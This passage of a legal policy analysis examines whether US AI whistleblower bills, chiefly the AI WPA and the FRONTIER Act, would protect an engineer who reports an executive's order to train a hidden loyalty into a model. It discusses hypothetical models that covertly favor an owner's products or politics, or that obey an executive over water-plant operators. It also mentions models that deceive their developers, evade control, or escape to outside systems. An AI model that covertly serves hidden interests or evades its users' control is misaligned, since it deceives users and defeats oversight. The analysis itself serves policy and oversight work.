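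The time limits are also confusing. The aviation procedure gives workers 90 days from the retaliation to complain to the Secretary, so an engineer fired on June 1 would have until August 30. Under the bill's separate limits for lawsuits, a worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after learning the important facts, and never more than 10 years after the retaliation.

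Read literally, the bill would bar a case that missed either the six-year or the three-year limit, but Gitau and colleagues read it as allowing whichever period ends later. Their reading makes more sense, because the 10-year limit would otherwise have no effect. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, has the same wording, which the law firm Berger Montague (2018) also reads as allowing either period.

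But these longer limits may not help the engineer much. A worker can't sue without first complaining to the Secretary, so missing the 90-day deadline could end the case years before the six-year limit expires. The mismatch may come from copying Dodd-Frank, which lets whistleblowers go straight to court. The engineer could argue that Congress wouldn't have included a six-year limit if it wanted most claims to expire after 90 days, but filing the complaint on time would be much safer.

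### Contracts that discourage reporting

The bill's ban on signing rights away also covers arbitration agreements. If the engineer had agreed to take every dispute to private arbitration, the company couldn't use that agreement to keep a retaliation claim away from the Secretary or a jury. The company also couldn't defend the firing on the grounds that the report broke a nondisclosure agreement.

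This only partly solves the problem of nondisclosure agreements, which Bullock and Arnold think it "clearly resolves." A company could still ask staff to sign a sweeping agreement, and an engineer who hadn't read the bill might believe it was binding. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that these agreements discourage people from reporting even when they are unenforceable. Gitau and colleagues propose making it illegal to impose such an agreement. The Securities and Exchange Commission already has a rule of this kind, and one case under it led to an $18 million penalty.

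### Back pay and unvested equity

For engineers at leading AI companies, the value of the bill's double back pay depends heavily on whether "back pay" includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data suggesting that the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. After a year out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if equity counted and about $480,000 to $620,000 if it didn't.

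Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let workers recover vested equity, meaning equity they have already earned. They think it would probably cover unvested equity too, but that claim is harder because courts have often treated the value of future shares as speculative, especially where the facts are uncertain. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options are not "wages". But that case concerned California law, and the AI WPA also offers compensatory damages, so the engineer would have another way to claim the loss. Still, the engineer might have to decide whether to report the order without knowing whether a court would replace most of what the company could take away.

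Companies can also threaten employees' equity without firing anyone. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees often depend on sales that the company organizes. A company could exclude a former engineer from the next sale for making a report. The engineer would have a good argument that this is illegal retaliation, because the bill uses the term "post-employment", but the bill doesn't mention equity. Sayidali and colleagues would expressly ban taking equity back as retaliation, while Gitau and colleagues would include equity in double back pay. Congress would need both changes, because a ban on taking back shares doesn't settle what a fired engineer should receive for shares that never vested.

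## Would other federal wording cover the order more clearly?

No federal bill discussed here mentions hidden loyalties, so an engineer would have to argue that the leadership order falls under wording Congress wrote for another purpose. Some of that wording fits the order better than the AI WPA's does. In the government case, the engineer's best protection is probably an existing law that covers employees of federal contractors. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would not protect whistleblowers, but it would create federal duties that some leadership orders would breach.

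### The amendment to the defense bill

The Congressional Record for June 24, 2026 lists Senate amendment 6115, which Grassley and Coons submitted to the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to the AI WPA's, and in August they thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. If the wording is that close, all four cases have the same results under the amendment as under the AI WPA.

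Sayidali and colleagues also credit the amendment with covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but the U.S. Senate bill already does both. The amendment would improve on the bill if it also covered people who work for a contractor's firm, such as the freelancer hired through a staffing company.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that a senator can still call it up later. The Record uses the same phrase for more than 230 amendments from that day, and most amendments of this kind never get a vote. The Senate does not appear to have voted on this one. House and Senate negotiators could still put the protections into the final text, but there is little time left. The watchdog group POGO (2026) describes the defense bill as "almost done".

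### The Great American AI Act

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation if they report violations of federal law, but not if they report dangers. Bullock criticizes this omission, which would leave the gap that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees complained about in 2024.

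In the shopping case, the engineer would lose almost nothing, because buying the wrong vacuum cleaner doesn't endanger public safety. The engineer might gain something, because the draft's definition of artificial intelligence closely follows the AI WPA's but doesn't exclude common commercial products, so a company couldn't argue that its shopping app falls outside the law. The politics case would stay about as weak as before.

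The engineer in the concealed-control case would lose the most protection under section 113. The AI WPA would let the engineer report that a water plant's operators don't really control their own security system, but section 113 would require a violation, such as hacking or fraud. A violation might be easy to find if the developer had promised the city that only the operators could direct the model. If the contract didn't address who could direct it and the executive sincerely wanted an emergency override, there could be a serious danger without any clear violation.

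The draft directs the federal AI testing center to develop voluntary standards against threats that include "model tampering". But ignoring a voluntary standard breaks no law, so section 113 wouldn't protect an engineer who reported only that a company had done so.

### A bill with duties but no protection

Obernolte followed the draft with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require safety plans, audits and incident reports from companies that train the most powerful models. It has no counterpart to section 113 and does not otherwise forbid retaliation.

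An engineer could still use the FRONTIER Act's reporting system. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set up a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers, but could choose whether to review reports from the public. If the company worked out that the engineer had sent a report, the bill wouldn't stop it from firing them.

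The FRONTIER Act would help the engineer mainly through other whistleblower laws. If Congress passed both bills, a breach of the FRONTIER Act would be an AI violation, and the engineer wouldn't have to prove a danger or a failure to respond to one. The Under Secretary would also write regulations and so would clearly be a regulatory official, unlike the staff of the testing center. Even if only the FRONTIER Act passed, an engineer in California could report a breach of it under the state's general whistleblower statute.

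Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that in August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add language on containment after OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face's systems. Such language would be aimed at models that escape their developers, whereas a model with a hidden loyalty does what its developer's leaders want. The FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, along with the AI WPA, unless Congress passes it first.

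### Is a change ordered by the chief executive "unauthorized"?

The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights. Giving a model a hidden loyalty through post-training is a modification because it changes the weights. Whether it is unauthorized depends on whose permission counts, which the bill doesn't specify. The natural reading is that the developer's permission counts, and a chief executive can usually give it.

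This definition would not cover even the "unauthorized modification" that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in May 2025, because that modification changed a system prompt and not the weights.

The engineer has a better argument based on the company's own rules. The bill would require every large developer to publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and to "comply with" it. A developer counts as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The plan must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification and how it ensures that its staff follow the plan.

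Suppose a company's plan requires two security officers to approve every change to the weights, and the chief executive tells the training team to skip that approval. The chief executive can normally speak for the company, but the company would have a federal duty to follow its plan, and the chief executive's order wouldn't remove that duty. The engineer wouldn't have to show that the change was "unauthorized", because breaking the plan would itself violate the Act.

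The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. In the water plant example, 77 days passed between the start of training and the plant's first use of the model. If the violation lasted that whole time, the company could owe up to $77 million.

This argument could work in all four cases, since a rule about who approves changes applies whether the change is meant to sell vacuum cleaners or to open a power plant's network. But it depends on the company's plan. If the plan lets the chief executive approve changes alone, the order complies with it. The company could also argue that its approval rule covers only changes that affect catastrophic risk, because these plans are meant to address that risk. Rewriting the plan to suit the order would be harder, since the company would have to publish a justification for any significant change to the plan within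 30 days.

The Under Secretary could solve much of this problem by regulation. The bill requires minimum standards for safety plans, and these standards could require independent approval and permanent logs for every change to the weights, including changes that executives order. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similar controls. An order to evade these requirements would then be much easier to report as a federal violation.

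A developer would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Executives who knowingly ordered an unauthorized change would know enough as soon as staff made the change. If the company had not reported it after four days, the engineer could report that failure as a second violation.

### Deceiving the developer and evading the user

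Another kind of critical safety incident involves a model that uses "deceptive techniques against its frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. A hidden loyalty is almost the reverse, because in all four cases the developer's leaders know what the model is doing and it deceives users and customers.

The definition might apply if one executive had acted without the company's knowledge, for example by having the model trained to hide its loyalty from the company's safety team. The engineer could then argue that the model was deceiving the developer, since the developer is the company and not the executive. That argument fails if the leadership as a whole approved the plan. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, so a bias toward the owner's vacuum cleaners would not qualify.

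The bill comes closer to covering the concealed-control case in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes the risk that a model will cause great harm while "evading control of such developer or a user". The words "or a user" help the engineer's case, because the water plant's operators are users and the model is built to evade their control. The bill mentions the developer and the user separately, which suggests that evading either one's control is enough. The engineer could use that reading to answer a claim by the company that the model isn't evading control because it is obeying the executive.

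The harm must also be very large. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on the model, or the model's use or release, will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A poisoned water supply could easily meet that test, but a break-in at a retailer almost certainly wouldn't.

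The single-incident rule also excludes some serious harms that the AI WPA might cover. If an assistant recommended faulty carbon monoxide alarms, more than 50 people might eventually die, but probably in separate homes on separate nights. Soldiers who relied on bad body armor might also die in many separate attacks. Chambers's traffic accidents were enough to show a substantial and specific danger, but would fall far below this threshold.

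The FRONTIER Act requires companies to assess, manage and disclose catastrophic risks but doesn't forbid creating them, so even a hidden loyalty that creates such a risk doesn't automatically violate the bill. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts as a critical safety incident only once it has happened, which is too late to help the engineer.

The engineer would therefore look for a duty the company had broken while hiding the loyalty. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures, then report the results to the Under Secretary. If the company left the executive's secret access out of that report, it could be liable for a material omission.

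The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order suspending a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Most of the recipients the engineer could report to now don't have a power that strong. But the bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a developer's model because of such a risk, so a developer might challenge a CISA instruction telling agencies to disconnect its model for that reason. An engineer with evidence of such a risk would do well to send it to the Secretary as well as to the FBI or CISA.

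### A false impression in a public report

The FRONTIER Act's most useful provision for the ordinary cases has no casualty threshold. It would require a developer to publish a report that covers each new frontier model's "intended utilization" by the time it released the model. The developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about that subject.

Suppose the report describes an assistant as a tool for impartial product research, although the company's leaders ordered staff to train it to favor the owner's brand. The description gives a false impression of the model's purpose, and the leaders who gave the order knew it was false. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot described as a neutral source of political information, or a model offered to agencies for objective analysis. The bill makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good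 faith, but a company that was deliberately hiding a bias could hardly use it.

The argument is weaker if the report describes the model only as "a general-purpose assistant". The company would say that "intended utilization" means the tasks users are supposed to give the model, such as writing or research, and that the description is true. The engineer could reply that selling the owner's products is also an intended use, and that leaving it out conveys a false impression. That reading is plausible, but courts might hesitate to read a short product description as a promise to disclose every purpose behind a model's training.

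In the concealed-control case, the engineer could rely on the more specific requirement that the report include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If a test showed that the model obeyed the executive over a power plant's operators, and the company left that result out, the omission would be much easier to prove than a misleading description of the model's purpose. A company that released the model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing the report. But it would still have to send the report to the Under Secretary, and knowingly lying in it could also be a criminal false statement to the government.

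These duties apply only to frontier models, which the bill defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A shopping assistant that runs on a small model wouldn't be covered. The company would also make the false statement only when it filed its report, so an engineer who objected on the day of the order would still have to argue that a violation was coming.

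### Auditors and state laws

Large developers would have to hire private, independent auditors each year to check whether they were following their safety plans. The auditors could examine internal records and question staff, so an engineer might naturally tell them about the order. But the auditors would be neither government officials nor people "working for the employer" in the ordinary sense, so the AI WPA might not protect what the engineer told them.

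If Congress passed both bills, the FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to a company's staff, but the AI WPA might not stop the company from punishing staff for being candid with those auditors. Congress could fix this by adding FRONTIER Act auditors to the AI WPA's list of recipients.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would probably displace SB 53's ban on false statements about a developer's safety framework. If the AI WPA also passed, this could help the engineer, because a federal duty would replace a state duty that the AI WPA doesn't cover. If the AI WPA didn't pass, parts of SB 53's own whistleblower protection might cover little. California's general whistleblower statute should still apply, because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws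 that don't target AI developers.

Another provision would require privately held developers to tell the Under Secretary who owns 5% or more of them. That wouldn't reveal a hidden loyalty, but it could help investigators by suggesting whom a model might be loyal to. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had a somewhat better chance of finding a hidden loyalty when they had an idea of whom to test for.

### Abuse of authority

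The law for federal employees protects reports of an "abuse of authority", which the AI WPA leaves out. The board that hears federal employees' appeals defines the term as a federal official's arbitrary or capricious use of power that harms someone's rights or brings personal gain to the official or to "preferred other persons". The board has held that even a minor abuse can qualify.

That phrase describes what is wrong with a hidden loyalty better than any of the AI WPA's definitions. The harm in the politics case is hard to describe as a danger or a fraud, but easy to describe as someone using control over a widely trusted tool to benefit themselves. Congress could add the phrase to the AI WPA with a short amendment.

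The phrase is hard to apply to private executives because it was meant for public officials, whose power exists to serve the public. An official who steers business to a friend abuses that power, but a retail executive who promotes the company's own vacuum cleaners is doing what shareholders expect. A court would need some way to decide when a private executive had misused authority, and the obvious test is whether the executive put personal interests ahead of the company's. That test would cover an executive who secretly made a model serve them personally, but not an order that the whole leadership gave for the company's benefit, even if the order misled millions of customers.

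### The law for government contractors

"Abuse of authority" is much easier to apply when there is a government contract. Two existing laws use the phrase to protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. 41 U.S.C. 4712 covers most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority relating to a contract, violations of law relating to a contract, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

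The civilian law defines abuse of authority as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is "inconsistent with" the agency's mission or the successful performance of the contract. The defense law has a similar definition. If the Department of Veterans Affairs buys a model to compare suppliers, and an executive at the vendor orders staff to make it favor the owner's companies, the order defeats the purpose of the contract. An engineer who reported the order wouldn't need to show that the vendor had lied on an invoice, that anyone was in danger or that the vendor had failed to respond.

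The company would probably argue that the order wasn't arbitrary because it had an obvious commercial purpose. But giving a customer dishonest advice for private gain is hard to describe as a legitimate way to perform a contract for advice. The company might also argue that only a government official can abuse authority. The definition doesn't contain that limit, and it would be odd to infer it in a law about misconduct in government contracts.

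These laws also solve the recipient problem by covering reports to the official who oversees the contract, inspectors general, members of Congress, the Government Accountability Office and law enforcement. An engineer could report directly to the official who can stop using the model. A worker who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the inspector general, compared with 90 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor under the AI WPA. If 210 days pass without relief, the worker can go to court. However, the contractor laws don't offer double back pay.

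The contractor laws would also help in the concealed-control case if a federal agency was the customer. They would do little in the ordinary shopping and politics cases, because a bias in a developer's consumer app is unrelated to its federal contracts, however large, unless the government is buying the same model. The civilian law also excludes intelligence agencies, whose contractors have separate protections.

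The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, a proposal to expand these laws, would protect workers who refuse an order that would break a law related to their contract. That would help an engineer who refused to train the model but never reported the order. The proposal does not appear to have become law.

### Other bipartisan bills from 2025

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, would reward and protect people who report violations of export controls. *Amendments Submitted and Proposed*, a list in the Congressional Record, shows that Senator John Barrasso proposed an amendment to it on Rounds's behalf, so the bill has gone further in the Senate than the AI WPA. It mainly concerns the smuggling of advanced chips. A secret bias toward an American owner isn't an export, so the bill might help an engineer only if the order also involved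 an illegal transfer of technology abroad, such as sending a model's weights to a foreign government that the owner wanted to please.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program. The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, but it would let the department ask for training data, where a hidden loyalty is easier to find. If the company withheld the data to hide what it had done, it would violate a federal duty, and an engineer could report that under the AI WPA.

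Together, these two bills cover little of what the FTC whistleblower bill would cover in the shopping case, and neither covers much in the politics case.

### What could Congress write instead?

The most direct change would be to add covert manipulation to the AI WPA's definition of "AI violation". The new entry could cover knowingly training an AI system to favor the interests of a particular person or organization, while concealing this from the people who use or buy it, if the concealed fact would matter to them. This would cover all four cases, including the politics case, where other wording mostly fails. The engineer wouldn't need to find another law the order broke. It also wouldn't matter whether Congress deleted the failure-to-respond condition, since that applies only to dangers.

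The drawback of this wording is its breadth. Nearly every company trains its chatbot in ways that serve the company, such as making it polite about the company's own products. Anthropic's initially hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 might also qualify if someone argued that giving weaker help to people building advanced AI protected Anthropic from competitors. The words "would matter to them" would exclude some trivial cases, but courts would have to decide which ones, and companies would worry about employees disclosing ordinary training decisions as manipulation.

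The entry would also face a First Amendment objection, because a chatbot's political slant may be protected speech. But the AI WPA would only stop the company from retaliating against someone who told the government about the slant, not ban or punish the slant itself. A company could still argue that it has a right to keep editorial decisions confidential, so Congress might limit the entry to systems that a company presents as neutral. That would make the law easier to defend in court but would leave out companies that say nothing about neutrality.

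A narrower change would extend "AI security vulnerability" to the integrity of a system, as the 2024 Secure AI Act did, but without requiring a third party. The definition could cover any feature or lapse that lets someone, including an officer of the developer, secretly direct a system against the instructions of the people entitled to control it. This would clearly cover the concealed-control case, and the engineer could report it on the first day of training without proving how likely a disaster was.

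It would not address slanted advice. It could also cover legitimate security measures, since a developer may not want customers to know how it would shut down a dangerous model. Congress could exempt controls that the customer has agreed to in general terms, but a company might then bury the agreement in a long contract.

Congress could also require developers to state, in the public reports that the FRONTIER Act would require, whether they have trained the model to favor any person, company or political cause. A false answer would violate federal law, so the AI WPA would protect an engineer who reported it. This change would be clearer than asking courts to interpret "intended utilization". But it would cover only frontier models, and Congress would have to pass both bills. Companies could also challenge the requirement under the First Amendment because it would make them speak about their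 models' political leanings. A cautious company might announce that its model "may reflect the company's interests". That statement would be true but would tell users almost nothing, and it would make a hidden loyalty harder to report as a lie.
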